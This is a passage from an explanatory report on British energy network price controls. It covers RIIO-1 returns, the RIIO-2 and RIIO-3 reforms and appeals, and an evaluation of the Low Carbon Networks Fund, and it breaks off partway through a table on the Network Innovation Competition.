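The companies had a stronger argument about service. In electricity distribution, customer satisfaction rose from 8.0 out of 10 before the price control to 9.1, and new connections became about 30% faster. By Ofgem's final count, customers had 19% fewer interruptions and lost supply for 12% less time than at the start. Transmission reliability was 99.997% in the final year.

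Customers also received part of every underspend. In distribution, they received £434m of the £1,014m. In transmission, Ofgem calculated that customers' share was £2 billion and the companies' share was £1.8 billion. The companies' share is much higher than the £800m forecast in 2019, partly because Ofgem calculated it before the corrections at the end of the price control. The returns in the table above include those corrections, which barely changed them.

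It is less clear that networks became cheaper. The trade body said costs had fallen 17% in real terms since privatisation. The National Audit Office found that they had risen in recent years, although the networks were serving more customers and providing a better service. Both can be true, because costs could have fallen sharply after privatisation and risen later. Ofgem had begun to measure whether the improvements were worth the extra cost, but poor historical data held back the work.

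The National Audit Office concluded that electricity customers had received a good service, but that "it has cost consumers more than it should have". Ofgem accepted much of the criticism and proposed changes for RIIO-2, including a lower baseline and a return to five-year controls. It defended some of its original decisions as reasonable given what it knew at the time, but continued to question whether the high returns were legitimate.

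### What the companies gave back

Citizens Advice wanted the companies to return the £7.5 billion voluntarily, and wanted the government to force them if they refused. It cited the water industry, where companies had returned £435m of a windfall of about £1.2 billion after working with their regulator in 2013.

By January 2020, four of the nine electricity companies had agreed to contributions worth about £750m:

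- National Grid's transmission business gave up £590m of its allowances.
- Western Power Distribution returned £77m of funding for cancelled rail electrification projects.
- Scottish Hydro Electric Transmission contributed about £65m, partly by returning unspent money and partly by not claiming extra allowances.
- Scottish Power Transmission committed up to £20m to a fund for low-carbon projects and vulnerable customers.

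SGN, a gas distributor, also returned money, according to Citizens Advice.

The contributions cost shareholders much less than £750m, because customers would have received a share of any unspent allowance anyway. Nearly 90% of the total was money for projects that had not gone ahead, and customers depended on each company's willingness to give it up. The other five electricity companies had made no voluntary contribution. One of them, UK Power Networks, kept £470m of its underspend over the full eight years.

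## What Ofgem changed in RIIO-2 and RIIO-3

In RIIO-1, customers got back the full funding for a cancelled project only if the company chose to return it. In RIIO-2, Ofgem made these refunds compulsory for specified work and changed most of the other terms that had let companies earn high returns without performing especially well. RIIO-2 ran from April 2021 to March 2026 for transmission and gas distribution, and runs from April 2023 to March 2028 for electricity distribution.

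| Fault in RIIO-1 | Ofgem's change |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in a settlement lasted eight years | Five-year price controls |
| The cost of equity stayed fixed while interest rates fell | Yearly updates to the cost of equity |
| Companies kept about half or more of an underspend, even if the allowance had been too high | Lower sharing factors |
| Companies kept part of the money for work they didn't do | Price control deliverables |
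| Companies were already beating their power-cut targets at the start | Targets that Ofgem can update |
| No general rule returned excess profits to customers | Adjustment of returns that stray far from the baseline |
| Ofgem set allowances years before anyone knew what work would be needed | More re-openers |

The shorter term limits how long a mistake can last. Most of the other changes reduce what it costs in the meantime.

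### Refunds for work not done

A price control deliverable is a specified piece of work with its own funding. If the company doesn't deliver it, Ofgem removes the funding from the allowance before applying the sharing factor, so the company can't keep a share of the unspent money.

Suppose Ofgem allows £100m for replacing 100 transformers. The company can do the work for £950,000 each, and its sharing factor is 40%.

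| Transformers replaced | Company spends | Company gains under an ordinary allowance | Company gains under a deliverable |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | £95m | £2.0m | £2.0m |
| 80 | £76m | £9.6m | £1.6m |
| None | £0 | £40.0m | £0 |

Under the ordinary allowance, the company gains most by doing nothing. Under the deliverable, it gains most by doing all the work cheaply.

But funding tied to a deliverable can also pay for work that has become unnecessary. Suppose the company inspects the transformers and finds that £2m of repairs would keep 20 of them running for another decade. If it replaces those 20 anyway, it spends £19m of a £20m allowance and gains £0.4m. If it repairs them and Ofgem gives no credit for the repairs, it loses the £20m allowance and bears £0.8m of the repair cost. The company is therefore better off replacing the transformers, even though repairing them would cost £17m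 less.

Ofgem can avoid this by accepting the repairs as an adequate substitute, but then its engineers have to judge whether they are. Frontier Economics warned in 2010 about this drift towards supervising inputs. For some equipment, RIIO-3 therefore keeps the Network Asset Risk Metric, which lets the company choose the work, although the metric's risk scores are hard to check.

### Keeping returns near the baseline

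The return adjustment mechanism covers mistakes that the other rules miss. It does not change a company's return within a set margin of the baseline, but it shares any gain or loss beyond that margin with customers.

Suppose the baseline return is 6%, and a company and its customers split equally any excess or shortfall beyond three percentage points either side of it. A company with £1,000m of equity that earns 11% is two points above the 9% upper limit, so it gives half of that excess, £10m a year, back to customers and ends up with 10%. If it earned only 1%, customers would pay it an extra £10m a year, raising its return to 2%. Customers therefore also help to support the returns of companies that perform very badly.

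A three-point margin would have made little difference in RIIO-1. Only three of the nine electricity companies had an operational return more than three points above their baseline. The highest return, Electricity North West's, would have fallen from 10.3% to about 9.7%. National Grid's transmission business would have kept its full return, despite spending 25% less than its allowance, because that return was 2.5 points above the baseline. The mechanism also cannot correct a baseline that is too high, because it measures the distance from that baseline.

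Ofgem partly addresses that problem by updating the cost of equity each year using the latest risk-free rate, much as it already updated the cost of debt in RIIO-1. With a beta of 0.75 and an unchanged market return, a rise of one point in the risk-free rate adds only 0.25 points to the allowed return, or £2.5m a year before tax on £1,000m of equity. Interest rates have risen since Ofgem set RIIO-2, so the update has benefited the companies.

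RIIO-2 left another source of unearned returns in place. Companies with fixed-rate debt gained when inflation was high, as the electricity distributors probably did near the end of RIIO-1. Suppose lenders finance £600m of a company's RAV at a fixed 4%. Ofgem expects 2% inflation, so it allows a real return of 2% on this part of the RAV and raises the RAV with inflation. If inflation is 2%, customers provide £24m, which equals the interest owed to the lenders. If inflation is 10%, customers provide £72m, partly through a higher RAV that they will pay off later, but the lenders are still owed only £24m in interest, so shareholders gain the other £48m.

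Ofgem addressed this in RIIO-3 by setting the allowance for fixed-rate debt in cash terms. In the example, customers would pay £24m whatever happened to inflation.

### The attempt to deduct outperformance in advance

Ofgem also set the baseline return for RIIO-2 below its estimate of the cost of equity. The companies had beaten their RIIO-1 baselines by a wide margin, and Ofgem expected them to do so again, so it tried to claim some of those gains in advance. The deduction became known as the "outperformance wedge".

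Suppose investors require a 4.55% return and Ofgem expects the average company to gain 0.25 percentage points from savings and output rewards. Ofgem could set the baseline return at 4.30%, and the average company would still earn 4.55%. But a company that spent exactly its allowances and just met its targets would earn less than investors required. Ofgem would also make the same deduction for every company, including those that had never earned an extra return.

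In March 2021, nine licence holders asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) for permission to appeal against RIIO-2. The decisions they challenged provided more than £30 billion of funding, according to Brick Court Chambers (2021), a group of barristers. Utility Week reported that the networks considered the wedge arbitrary and unprecedented.

The CMA issued its ruling on 28 October 2021. *ELMA Final Determination Vol.4*, the volume on remedies, lists the wedge among the decisions that Ofgem got wrong. The CMA quashed that decision and substituted its own, though the law also allowed it to send the decision back to Ofgem. Utility Week reported that the CMA did this because Ofgem had not adequately shown why its many other tools gave customers "insufficient protection".

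This reasoning does not imply that the companies would fail to beat their targets. Ofgem had introduced new protections and then made a further deduction in case they didn't work. It decided on the deduction before RIIO-2 began, so it could not yet have had evidence that the protections would fail.

Ofgem won the larger argument about the cost of equity. The CMA left the estimate at 4.55% after inflation, according to Oxera's *RIIO-2 appeals*, but companies would receive all of it because the CMA had removed the wedge. The CMA also cut 0.2 percentage points from the annual efficiency gains that Ofgem had assumed companies could make.

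The ruling also limited how Ofgem could change a settlement later. Ofgem had written some licence conditions so that it could modify them during the price control, which it called "self-modification". The CMA found that this exceeded Ofgem's legal powers, Utility Week reported, and quashed the conditions for the two Scottish transmission companies. It told Ofgem to use the standard procedure, under which companies can appeal against each modification. A regulator that settles less in advance therefore leaves more of its later decisions open to appeal.

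### Early results from RIIO-2

There is little evidence so far about whether the new rules worked. Cadent, the largest gas distributor, claims in its *Notice of Appeal* against RIIO-3 that it is the only company expected to meet all of its RIIO-2 outputs, though it had a reason to present its record favourably. If the claim is right, every other company in the comparison is expected to miss at least one output, but a company could miss one minor target and still provide a good service.

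Readers would also need to treat early figures for returns with caution. Four years into RIIO-1, National Grid's forecast underspend on ageing transmission equipment was 20%, but at the end Ofgem calculated it as 40%. Ofgem published its draft decisions on the condition of the transmission and gas networks a year after RIIO-1 ended. If it takes as long this time, it will not settle before 2027 how much of the RIIO-2 work companies delivered.

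### What RIIO-3 pays for

RIIO-3 runs from 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2031 for transmission and gas distribution. The table gives the main terms from Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025), in 2023–24 prices.

| | Upfront funding | Change from draft decision | Cost of equity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Electricity transmission | £10.7bn | +£1.8bn | 5.70% |
| Gas transmission | £3.2bn | +£0.7bn | 6.12% |
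| Gas distribution | £14.8bn | +£2.0bn | 6.12% |
| Total | £28.7bn | +£4.5bn | |

Reports from the time of the announcement give a lower total of £28.1bn. The Construction Index's *Energy grid work worth £28bn over next five years* put the funding at £17.8bn for gas and £10.3bn for electricity, and the law firm Ashurst gave the same total. The £28.7bn figure is the better one to use because it comes from the later text of the decision and matches that text's figures for each sector. It is higher by £0.4bn for electricity and £0.2bn for gas. The reason for the increase is unclear, because the document still has its original date of 4 December 2025 and Ofgem's web page for the decision, *RIIO-3 Final Determinations for the Electricity Transmission, Gas Distribution and Gas Transmission*, has no note of a revision.

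The cost of equity is well above the 4.55% that the CMA upheld in 2021, although the figures assume different amounts of debt in some sectors. Ofgem attributes the increase to higher interest rates and changes to its method. Interest rates alone are unlikely to explain it. With a beta of 0.75 and a fixed market return, the risk-free rate would have to rise by more than six percentage points to take the cost of equity from 4.55% to 6.12%.

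The upfront funding is about a third of the £90bn or so that companies may invest by 2031. Most of the rest is for electricity transmission, where Ofgem thinks more than £70bn may be needed. At least £44bn of that is already committed, counting the upfront funding and projects that Ofgem approved earlier. Ofgem will release the remainder when the need for each project and its cost become clearer.

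Strategic projects in the national plan drawn up by the National Energy System Operator, which runs the electricity system, will receive automatic approval. Ofgem will use independent technical advisers to assess costs faster, and companies will get more money to design projects before full approval. These measures should shorten the delays that re-openers can cause, but they also make the quality of the national plan more important.

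Ofgem has introduced a "stepped" sharing factor for electricity transmission, under which the company's share of an overspend or underspend changes with its size. The aim is to balance the incentive to save against the risk of delivering large projects. In one illustrative version, a company bears 30% of the first £50m of an overspend and 10% of anything above that. If it overspends by £200m, it loses £30m, compared with £60m if it had borne 30% throughout. This better protects shareholders if a project goes badly wrong, but it weakens the incentive to save after the first £50m, because they pay only 10p of each extra pound.

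Ofgem also strengthened the rewards for delivering new lines early or on time, connecting customers more quickly and relieving bottlenecks. It wants companies to get more out of existing lines too, for example through dynamic line rating, which adjusts a line's power limit to the weather. Wind and cold air cool the wires, so a line can often carry more than a fixed limit would allow. Companies can earn a higher additional return than before if they beat their targets and their investment reduces bills.

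The gas terms changed less. National Gas will receive 79% of what it asked for and keep its sharing factor of 39%, but Ofgem will check more closely that it completes the work. Gas distributors will get more money to replace iron mains after changes to HSE's policy, and a new incentive to repair leaks quickly. This incentive should be less likely to pay companies twice than the leakage rewards in RIIO-1, because replacing a pipe doesn't in itself make repairs elsewhere faster.

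Ofgem expects RIIO-3 to add about £108 a year to a typical household's network charges by 2031. Of this, £30 is for expanding the electricity transmission network, £68 is for ordinary running costs, maintenance and financing, and £10 is for paying off new gas investment faster, so that less of the cost falls on future customers. Ofgem also expects savings of about £80 a year elsewhere on the bill, partly from fewer payments to generators whose power the grid cannot carry, which leaves a net cost of about £30 a year. The £80 is a saving compared with not making the investment, and it depends on companies finishing the new lines on time.

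### The RIIO-3 appeals

Five gas distribution licence holders appealed against RIIO-3. They objected to Ofgem's assumption that even the most efficient company could improve its productivity by 1% a year. None of the transmission companies appealed, according to GEMA, Ofgem's governing body.

A small change in this figure has a large effect on allowances. If Ofgem had used 0.8% instead, and the assumption applied equally to all spending from the first year, the gas distributors' allowances would have been roughly £90m higher over the five years.

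The companies argued that Ofgem was wrong to assume that Britain's productivity slowdown would not affect them. Citizens Advice (2026) opposed the appeal, arguing that productivity estimates based on firms in competitive markets were probably too low for regulated monopolies, which should be able to improve faster. SGN, which holds two of the five licences, also challenged the statistical model behind its allowances and the way Ofgem had replaced its forecasts for iron mains with an industry-wide calculation.

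In August 2026 the CMA provisionally rejected all of these arguments in its *Summary of provisional determinations* (2026). It issued its final determinations on 29 October, after extending its deadline by a month at the parties' request, according to its *Energy licence modification appeals 2026* (2026). The August findings are therefore evidence only of the CMA's view at that stage, not of the final outcome.

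Companies may find it easier to win such appeals in future. Wales & West Utilities asked the High Court to overturn the CMA's decision on its RIIO-2 appeal. The court dismissed the claim in 2026 but disagreed with the CMA's description of the legal test. The CMA had looked for an alternative that was "clearly superior" to Ofgem's approach. According to Mondaq's *High Court Provides Valuable Guidance On Correct Test In Energy Price Control*, the court thought a "materially" better alternative was enough. Its comments did not affect the result, but future appellants will probably rely on them.

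In a separate dispute over electricity distribution, Northern Powergrid appealed against its current settlement on two grounds. The CMA allowed one and dismissed the other (*Final determination*, 2023).

### Better protection and weaker incentives

Lower sharing factors give customers more of each saving but give companies less reason to look for savings. With a sharing factor of 64%, which some gas distributors had in RIIO-1, customers receive £36m of a £100m saving. With a factor of 39%, they receive £61m. Customers would receive less under the lower factor only if companies' savings fell below about £59m.

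That comparison covers only one price control. A lasting saving also reduces later allowances, and customers then receive all of it, so they lose more than the calculation implies if a company stops looking for such savings. But if an underspend comes from an allowance that was too high, a lower sharing factor does no harm, because there was no efficiency to encourage. CEPA and the National Audit Office found that RIIO-1's underspends came from both efficiency and excessive allowances, but neither could separate the two precisely. A lower factor is therefore a reasonable precaution, particularly for new transmission projects, where Ofgem has few past costs for comparison.

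Re-openers involve a similar compromise. Under RIIO-3, Ofgem can wait until a project is needed before funding it, so customers are less likely to pay for projects that never go ahead. But a company that negotiates its allowance project by project has less reason to plan for the whole period, and one that expects Ofgem to cover rising costs has less reason to resist them. Delay can also be expensive, because customers keep paying generators to switch off if a new line is late.

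The incentives for electricity transmission still carry some of RIIO-1's risk of overpaying companies. Ofgem set a generous baseline in RIIO-1 partly because it expected heavy investment. It now expects far more, and describes its baseline returns as "competitive" and its incentives as "compelling". If these terms prove too generous, customers are better protected than in RIIO-1, because the terms last five years, part of the cost of equity follows the market, and very high returns trigger an adjustment. But none of these protections would fully recover the cost of a baseline that was moderately too high.

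All of this gives Ofgem more work. It began preparing RIIO-3 in September 2022, less than a year and a half into RIIO-2, and took more than three years to reach a decision that lasts five. During those five years it must also check deliverables, assess re-openers and defend any licence changes that companies challenge. The next electricity distribution control will run from 2028 to 2033. If its review follows the RIIO-3 timetable, the DNOs will submit their business plans around December 2026, and Ofgem will have to examine them while deciding how much of the remaining transmission investment to release.

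## The Low Carbon Networks Fund: a ring-fenced contest and its evaluation

Sharing factors, price control deliverables and re-openers suit work whose cost and result a company can roughly predict. Research is less predictable, and Ofgem has paid for it separately. Its first large scheme was the Low Carbon Networks Fund (LCNF), which offered the DNOs up to £500m between April 2010 and March 2015 to try new technology and commercial arrangements on working networks. The companies took up about half of the money. An evaluation in 2016 estimated that the projects could repay their cost several times over, but most of the benefits were still forecasts supplied by the companies.

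### Why a price-controlled company does too little research

A DNO that cuts its costs keeps the benefit only until the next review, which discouraged research under RPI-X. It also can't win customers from rivals by innovating, as a firm in a competitive market can. If an idea fails, the regulator may not let the DNO recover the cost from customers.

A hypothetical company under RPI-X could spend £10m on a trial with a 50% chance of saving £4m a year for 20 years. The expected saving is £40m, four times the cost. But the company keeps the savings only until the next review, three years after they begin. Those three years are worth £12m if the trial works and £6m on average, so the company would expect to lose £4m.

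A fund that pays 90% of the cost changes the decision, as the first column of the table shows. The second column shows a trial with twice the saving.

| | Trial that could save £4m a year | Trial that could save £8m a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected saving before the next review | £6m | £12m |
| Company's expected gain if it pays the full £10m | −£4m | £2m |
| Company's expected gain if a fund pays £9m | £5m | £11m |

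The company would run the second trial with its own money, so a fund that pays for it achieves nothing extra. Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the funding, which is all of the first trial's result and none of the second's. But the company has good reason to apply for funding for both, and Ofgem may not be able to tell them apart.

Some innovations also benefit people other than the company that pays for them. If a DNO finds a cheaper way to connect wind farms, much of the saving goes to the wind farms' owners. DNOs have another reason to be cautious, because their equipment lasts for decades and is connected to the equipment around it. A failed experiment could cut off customers, and the company would pay for that too under the power-cut incentive.

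*Innovation in regulated electricity distribution networks* (Frame, Hannon and colleagues, 2018) reports that after privatisation the DNOs' annual research spending fell steadily over three price controls, to about £1m in 2003–04. The Innovation Funding Incentive then let them charge customers for an average of 80% of their research costs, up to a limit of 0.5% of revenue. Spending rose to £12m in 2007–08, but the limit would have allowed about £20m. Some DNOs complained that the rules on what they could study were too narrow. A companion scheme, Registered Power Zones, paid extra for new ways of connecting generators but produced only four projects in five years.

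### How the fund worked

The LCNF made about five times as much money available as before, and customers paid for it through their network charges. It had three parts:

| | Available | Awarded | Projects | How companies got the money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Tier 1 | £80m | £29.5m | About 40 | Recovered part of the cost of small trials that met Ofgem's criteria |
| Tier 2 | £320m | £213m | 23 | Competed each year for up to £64m |
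| Discretionary rewards | £100m | | | Delivered a project well, or produced something of particular value |

The fund supported technology that worked in a laboratory but that DNOs did not yet use routinely. Engineers often rate a technology's maturity on a nine-point "technology readiness" scale, from basic principles (1) to equipment proven in operation (9). Tier 1 projects had to fall between 5 and 8. Tier 2 had no explicit range, but Ofgem wanted methods that nobody had tested at the scale and in the circumstances in which the company planned to use them.

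In a Tier 2 bid, a company had to show that the project would help the move to low-carbon energy, could save customers money and would produce knowledge useful to every DNO. It also had to explain how it would record and publish what it learned. Ofgem favoured bids with outside partners and outside money, and universities took part in 30 of the 63 projects that Frame and colleagues reviewed. Four of the six DNO groups named intellectual property as a barrier to partnership, particularly for small firms that depend on owning their inventions.

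The company had to contribute 10% of the cost, or £1m on a £10m project, which it could recover if it delivered the project successfully. In each bid, the company proposed its own "successful delivery reward criteria", such as finishing a trial by a certain date or publishing a report. Ofgem could also reward a project that failed to produce the expected benefits if the company had learned something valuable and shared it.

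About a dozen Tier 2 bids failed. In the first year, bids failed largely because companies had proposed similar ideas, and in later years because the companies had not shown enough benefit to customers. Tier 2 awards fell from the full £64m in the first year to £22m in the fifth.

Frame and colleagues suggest that after years of spending very little on research, the DNOs lacked the staff and ideas to use so much money. They also think the fund aimed at technology that was too mature. Many Tier 2 projects included much academic work, which suggests the ideas still needed development before a large demonstration. They would have preferred a fund that began with many small, early-stage projects and grew as the companies gained experience.

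The companies' innovation teams grew from 33 people in 2010 to 133 in 2015, according to *An Independent Evaluation of the LCNF* (2016), which Ofgem commissioned from the consultancies Pöyry and Ricardo. The number working on the commercial side rose from none to 14 over the same period.

### Interruptible connections, from trial to ordinary practice

Several projects tested a cheaper way to connect wind and solar generators. Normally, if a local line has no spare capacity, the DNO has to reinforce it before a new generator can connect, which can be slow and expensive. The alternative, which engineers call active network management, is to connect the generator to the existing line on condition that the DNO can reduce its output when the line is close to its limit. A control system measures the flow of power and automatically sends the instruction.

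Suppose a line can carry 30 megawatts (MW) away from an area whose generators produce at most 25MW. A new 10MW wind farm could overload the line by up to 5MW, but only when every generator is running close to full power. If this happens 5% of the time and the wind farm has to cut its output by an average of 3MW when it does, it loses about 1,300 megawatt-hours a year. At £50 per megawatt-hour, that comes to about £66,000 a year, or £1.3m over 20 years. If reinforcing the line would cost its owner £3m, accepting the interruptions costs less than half as much.

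By 2010, one of the four Registered Power Zones had already used active network management in Orkney to avoid expensive reinforcement. The LCNF paid companies to try it elsewhere and to work out the contracts.

SP Energy Networks began with a small Tier 1 project to look for technical and commercial problems that might cause a larger one to fail. It then won Tier 2 funding for Accelerating Renewable Connections, which had connected more than 50MW of generation to the company's higher-voltage lines by the time of the evaluation. The company planned to extend the new contracts to other customers during its first two RIIO price controls.

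WPD went furthest in turning its trial into normal business. Its Tier 2 project, the Low Carbon Hub, covered East Lincolnshire, where developers had considered parts of the network full. Many asked for and accepted the new type of connection. By 2016 WPD was running active network management in five zones and adding another every six months, and it aimed to cover its whole network by 2021. Customers in all four of its licence areas could also choose simpler versions, such as a connection that limits output at set times. WPD's ordinary construction, telecoms and control-room staff carried out its innovation projects, so the people who would later run the new connections already knew how they worked.

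UK Power Networks tested similar connections in Flexible Plug and Play, the only project to which Pöyry gave full marks. Pöyry thought that without it, some of the generators would probably not have connected. Others might have connected anyway, but at a higher cost that their owners would have taken longer to recover. The project's benefit for this second group is only the difference in cost, so it is much smaller than for the first.

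### What the evaluation counted

Pöyry and Ricardo sent questionnaires to the DNOs, their project partners and others in the industry, interviewed some of them, and consulted academics. They scored the completed projects against the fund's original criteria. For the financial estimate, they asked each DNO what its projects had saved so far and would save by March 2031. They compared the answers with published project reports and with one another, and corrected some double counting. But no independent data existed to verify the figures.

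By March 2016 the projects had produced benefits of £96 million, about a third of their cost. The DNOs expected another £1.7 billion to £2.3 billion over the next 15 years, so the projects had delivered only about 5% of the expected total by the time of the evaluation.

The table reconstructs the main calculation from Pöyry's rounded figures.

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Benefits the DNOs expected from April 2016 to March 2031 | £1,700m | £2,300m |
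| Benefits up to March 2016 | £96m | £96m |
| Less 20% that would have happened anyway | −£359m | −£479m |
| Less the cost of the projects and of running the fund | −£277m | −£277m |
| Net benefit | £1,160m | £1,640m |
| Net benefit if future benefits are discounted at 3.5% a year | £850m | £1,210m |

The evaluation puts the net benefit at £1.1 billion to £1.7 billion, and its summary puts the potential future net benefit at 4.5 to 6.5 times the cost of funding the scheme. Dividing the net benefits in the table by the roughly £250m that Ofgem awarded gives almost the same multiples.

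In its press release, Ofgem put the net benefit lower, at around £1 billion, or three times the cost. This figure is lower because it is discounted, meaning that benefits count for less the later they arrive. Pöyry did not discount its main estimate because most DNOs could not say when their benefits would arrive. As a check, it spread them evenly over the 15 years and discounted them at the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5%, which gave £800 million to £1.2 billion. Ofgem's £1 billion is the middle of that range. It is the better headline figure because customers paid for the projects years before most of the benefits were due.

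Ofgem also said the benefits could reach £4.8 billion to £8.1 billion if every DNO adopted the successful projects. Pöyry selected the projects that could work elsewhere and scaled up their benefits by the number of customers. For example, a project worth £10m to a company with a fifth of the country's customers would be worth £50m nationally. The total was £7 billion to £11 billion before discounting. The calculation leaves out what the other DNOs would spend to introduce the technology.

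It is unclear how Ofgem got from Pöyry's national range to its own. Discounting the £7 billion to £11 billion and subtracting the fund's cost gives about £5.1 billion to £8.2 billion, close to Ofgem's range. If 20% of the benefits would have happened anyway, the result falls to about £4.1 billion to £6.6 billion, so Ofgem may not have deducted them. Alternatively, Pöyry's national figure may exclude the benefits to the companies that ran the trials. Adding those benefits and deducting the 20% also gives a result close to Ofgem's range.

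Ofgem said the projects could save up to 215 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than Britain's energy supply sector emitted in 2015. That figure appears to be the top of the range for savings if the projects were adopted nationally. By March 2016 they had saved about 3 million tonnes.

### What would have happened anyway

The evaluation deducted 20% for the benefits it estimated the DNOs would have achieved without the fund. Pöyry defined three levels of innovation, and academics judged that the DNOs had been at the lowest level before 2010, with few projects and little interest from senior managers. The academics thought that companies at that level would have achieved about 20% of the benefits without help, compared with about 100% for companies already at the highest level.

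Pöyry then checked whether 20% was reasonable. It noted that 20% of all the benefits was roughly two thirds of the benefits from connecting generators. That seemed plausible, because government subsidies had created strong demand for connections and the DNOs would have had to find some way to meet it.

But if the whole deduction comes from generator connections, all the other benefits must depend entirely on the fund. Those include savings from delaying new substations and managing equipment better, which reduce the DNOs' own costs. A DNO had more reason to pursue these without help than to make connections cheaper for someone else. Pöyry answered that, without the fund, companies would have concentrated on savings they could make before the next review. This is reasonable for slow or risky projects, but the companies would probably have found some of these savings themselves.

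The DNOs also estimated that the fund's lessons had led directly to about 700MW of new connections, out of 17,000MW connected during the period. Pöyry took this as support for its 20% assumption. The figures show that most generators connected without the fund's help, but testing the assumption would require comparing the 700MW with the capacity for which companies had claimed benefits, rather than with all the capacity connected.

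The National Audit Office criticised this part of the evaluation in 2020. It accepted that estimating what would have happened anyway is always difficult, but said that Ofgem could have required a more advanced method. It also pointed out that the evaluators had to rely on the companies' own data on benefits, which varied in format and quality. The companies knew that Ofgem would use the evaluation to decide how much to put into the fund's successor, the Network Innovation Competition, so they had a reason to be optimistic.

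Pöyry tested deductions of 10% and 30%, which changed the net benefit by a few hundred million pounds. The table below shows the effect of larger changes and allows for the DNOs' forecasts being too high. It uses the low estimate, discounted at 3.5%.

| Share of forecast benefits that arrive | 20% would have happened anyway | 50% would have happened anyway | 80% would have happened anyway |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
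| All | £850m | £420m | £0m |
| Half | £320m | £100m | −£130m |
| A quarter | £60m | −£70m | −£190m |

The fund still breaks even if half the forecast benefits never arrive and half of the rest would have happened anyway. It loses money only if the companies badly overestimated the benefits, or if most of the benefits would have happened without the fund. So it probably repaid its cost, but nobody can say confidently whether the return was £100m or £1 billion.

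A better estimate would have been hard to produce. All six DNO groups took part, so there was no similar company outside the scheme to compare them with. Comparing the DNOs before and after 2010 would mix the fund's effects with those of renewable energy subsidies and, from 2015, RIIO. Ofgem could have checked how many companies with failed bids went ahead with their own money. If most did, the 20% estimate would be too low. This would have been only a rough test, because there were few failed bids and they were presumably weaker than the winners. Two of them also got funding later, one by bidding again and the other through a change to the company's licence.

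There is better evidence that the fund increased the amount of research. Four DNOs spent roughly £30m a year more on research with the LCNF than without it, and their other research spending stayed about the same. The fund therefore did not simply replace work already under way. The flat spending outside the fund also suggests that the companies were not yet willing to pay for more research themselves.

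Pöyry concluded that the DNOs had moved from a "low" level of innovation to a "moderate" one. Companies at the moderate level, the middle of its scale, adopt new methods slowly and often because someone else, such as the regulator, pushes them to. Pöyry did not think innovation was yet a core part of the DNOs' business.

### Whether the projects produced good evidence

Frame and colleagues judged the fund by what the industry learned from it. They argue that customers' money should reduce uncertainty, so a trial succeeds if it shows clearly whether a technology works, even if the technology does not. They read more than 100 documents from projects that had closed by the end of 2015 and scored each innovation from −4 (strong evidence against adopting it) to +4 (strong evidence for). A score near zero meant that the trial had done little to resolve whether the innovation should be adopted.

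The evidence was strong for monitoring equipment, for adjusting voltage to reduce demand, and for paying large businesses to use less power at busy times. It was much weaker for flexible demand from homes, electric cars and heat pumps. Trials of electricity storage were mostly inconclusive. Projects reached opposite conclusions on some technologies, and nobody had compared the trials to find out why.

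The companies were also cautious in most of the projects. In 51 of 59 cases, the control system managed a single piece of equipment or a small part of the network, whereas many plans for smart grids depend on coordinating equipment across a wide area. In the projects on controlling generators, the companies mainly demonstrated fairly well-established technology.

Frame and colleagues attribute part of the problem to poor experimental design. Some companies had not stated clearly what they wanted to find out or how. The delivery criteria did not help, because a company could meet them by completing the trial and publishing the promised reports, whatever the quality of the results. The criteria also gave companies little reason to report failed methods in detail.

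Pöyry's scoring had a similar weakness. A project got the top mark for sharing knowledge if the company had published a guide to repeating the work and held an event or webinar. All 11 completed Tier 2 projects received that mark and had met all their own delivery criteria.

The two approaches differ most on negative results. In SoLa Bristol, WPD tested batteries in customers' homes and concluded that they offered DNOs no worthwhile opportunity in the short or medium term. Pöyry gave the trial 73 out of 100, the lowest score of any completed Tier 2 project, partly because nobody was likely to use the result soon. By Frame and colleagues' standard, a well-supported finding like this would count as a success, since it could save other DNOs from paying for the same trial.

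Their scores also depend on judgement and on what the companies chose to publish. They are not independent of the evaluation, because they build on a 2016 review by three of the same researchers at the University of Strathclyde, which Pöyry used to judge which projects the DNOs were likely to adopt. By that measure, a large part of the forecast benefits came from innovations with good evidence behind them. But Frame and colleagues also found that the DNOs' survey answers were significantly more positive than the evidence in their own project reports justified. This is a good reason to doubt the upper end of the forecasts.

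Frame and colleagues summarise a 2016 study in which Rhodes and Van Diemen of Imperial College London reached a similar view from a small number of interviews. The interviewees thought the fund had stimulated research and encouraged a culture of innovation. They were less sure that the research was rigorous, or that the fund could support radical ideas.

### How much the companies adopted

Pöyry estimated that the DNOs had already made nearly 40% of the innovations part of their normal business. Another 40% or so were ready but not yet needed, and the rest required more development. Ofgem was more cautious in its press release, saying that 37% of the projects "could become business-as-usual now".

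The cautious wording fits the examples better. UK Power Networks had signed a contract with a customer to reduce demand at busy times, which let it postpone replacing two transformers and could save up to £1.9m by 2023. WPD was using a statistical method to estimate the load on small substations without installing monitors. Much of the rest was still planned. Electricity North West intended to control voltage at all its main local substations. SP Energy Networks intended to install 3,600 monitoring devices but had changed the voltage settings at only two sites.

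Other projects produced results that networks did not yet need. My Electric Avenue, run by Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks, studied how to prevent overloads when many people on one street charge electric cars. In 2016 few streets had that problem, because people had bought electric cars and heat pumps much more slowly than the government had forecast before the fund began. The results may become valuable later, but newer technology could make them obsolete first.

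In 2020 the National Audit Office found that companies made few purchases of alternatives to cables and substations. This is hard to reconcile with rapid adoption of LCNF innovations, although it does not show what became of each project. Ofgem thought some companies doubted that it would keep paying for such alternatives on the same terms. Pöyry had recommended that companies report every year on their progress in adopting each innovation after its trial ended. Such reports would have let Ofgem compare the forecast benefits with companies' actual savings.

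## From the Network Innovation Competition to the Strategic Innovation Fund

When the LCNF closed in March 2015, the DNOs moved to two innovation schemes that RIIO-1 provided for all the gas and electricity networks. The Network Innovation Competition (NIC) funded a few large projects chosen by contest, and the Network Innovation Allowance (NIA) gave each company a sum to spend on smaller ones. The Strategic Innovation Fund (SIF) replaced the NIC from 2021. Companies had proposed whatever ideas they liked under the NIC, but Ofgem sets the problems for the SIF and releases the money in stages.

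### A contest and an allowance

| | NIC | NIA |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | Electricity: £90m a year, later £70m. Gas: £20m a year | 0.5% to 0.7% of a company's revenue |
| Who chose the projects | Ofgem | The company, within Ofgem's rules |
| What a project had to do | Meet the NIA's conditions and speed up the move to low-carbon energy | Be novel, teach network companies something and bring customers a net financial benefit |
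| Projects by November 2019 | 18 in electricity, 7 in gas | About 500 in each |

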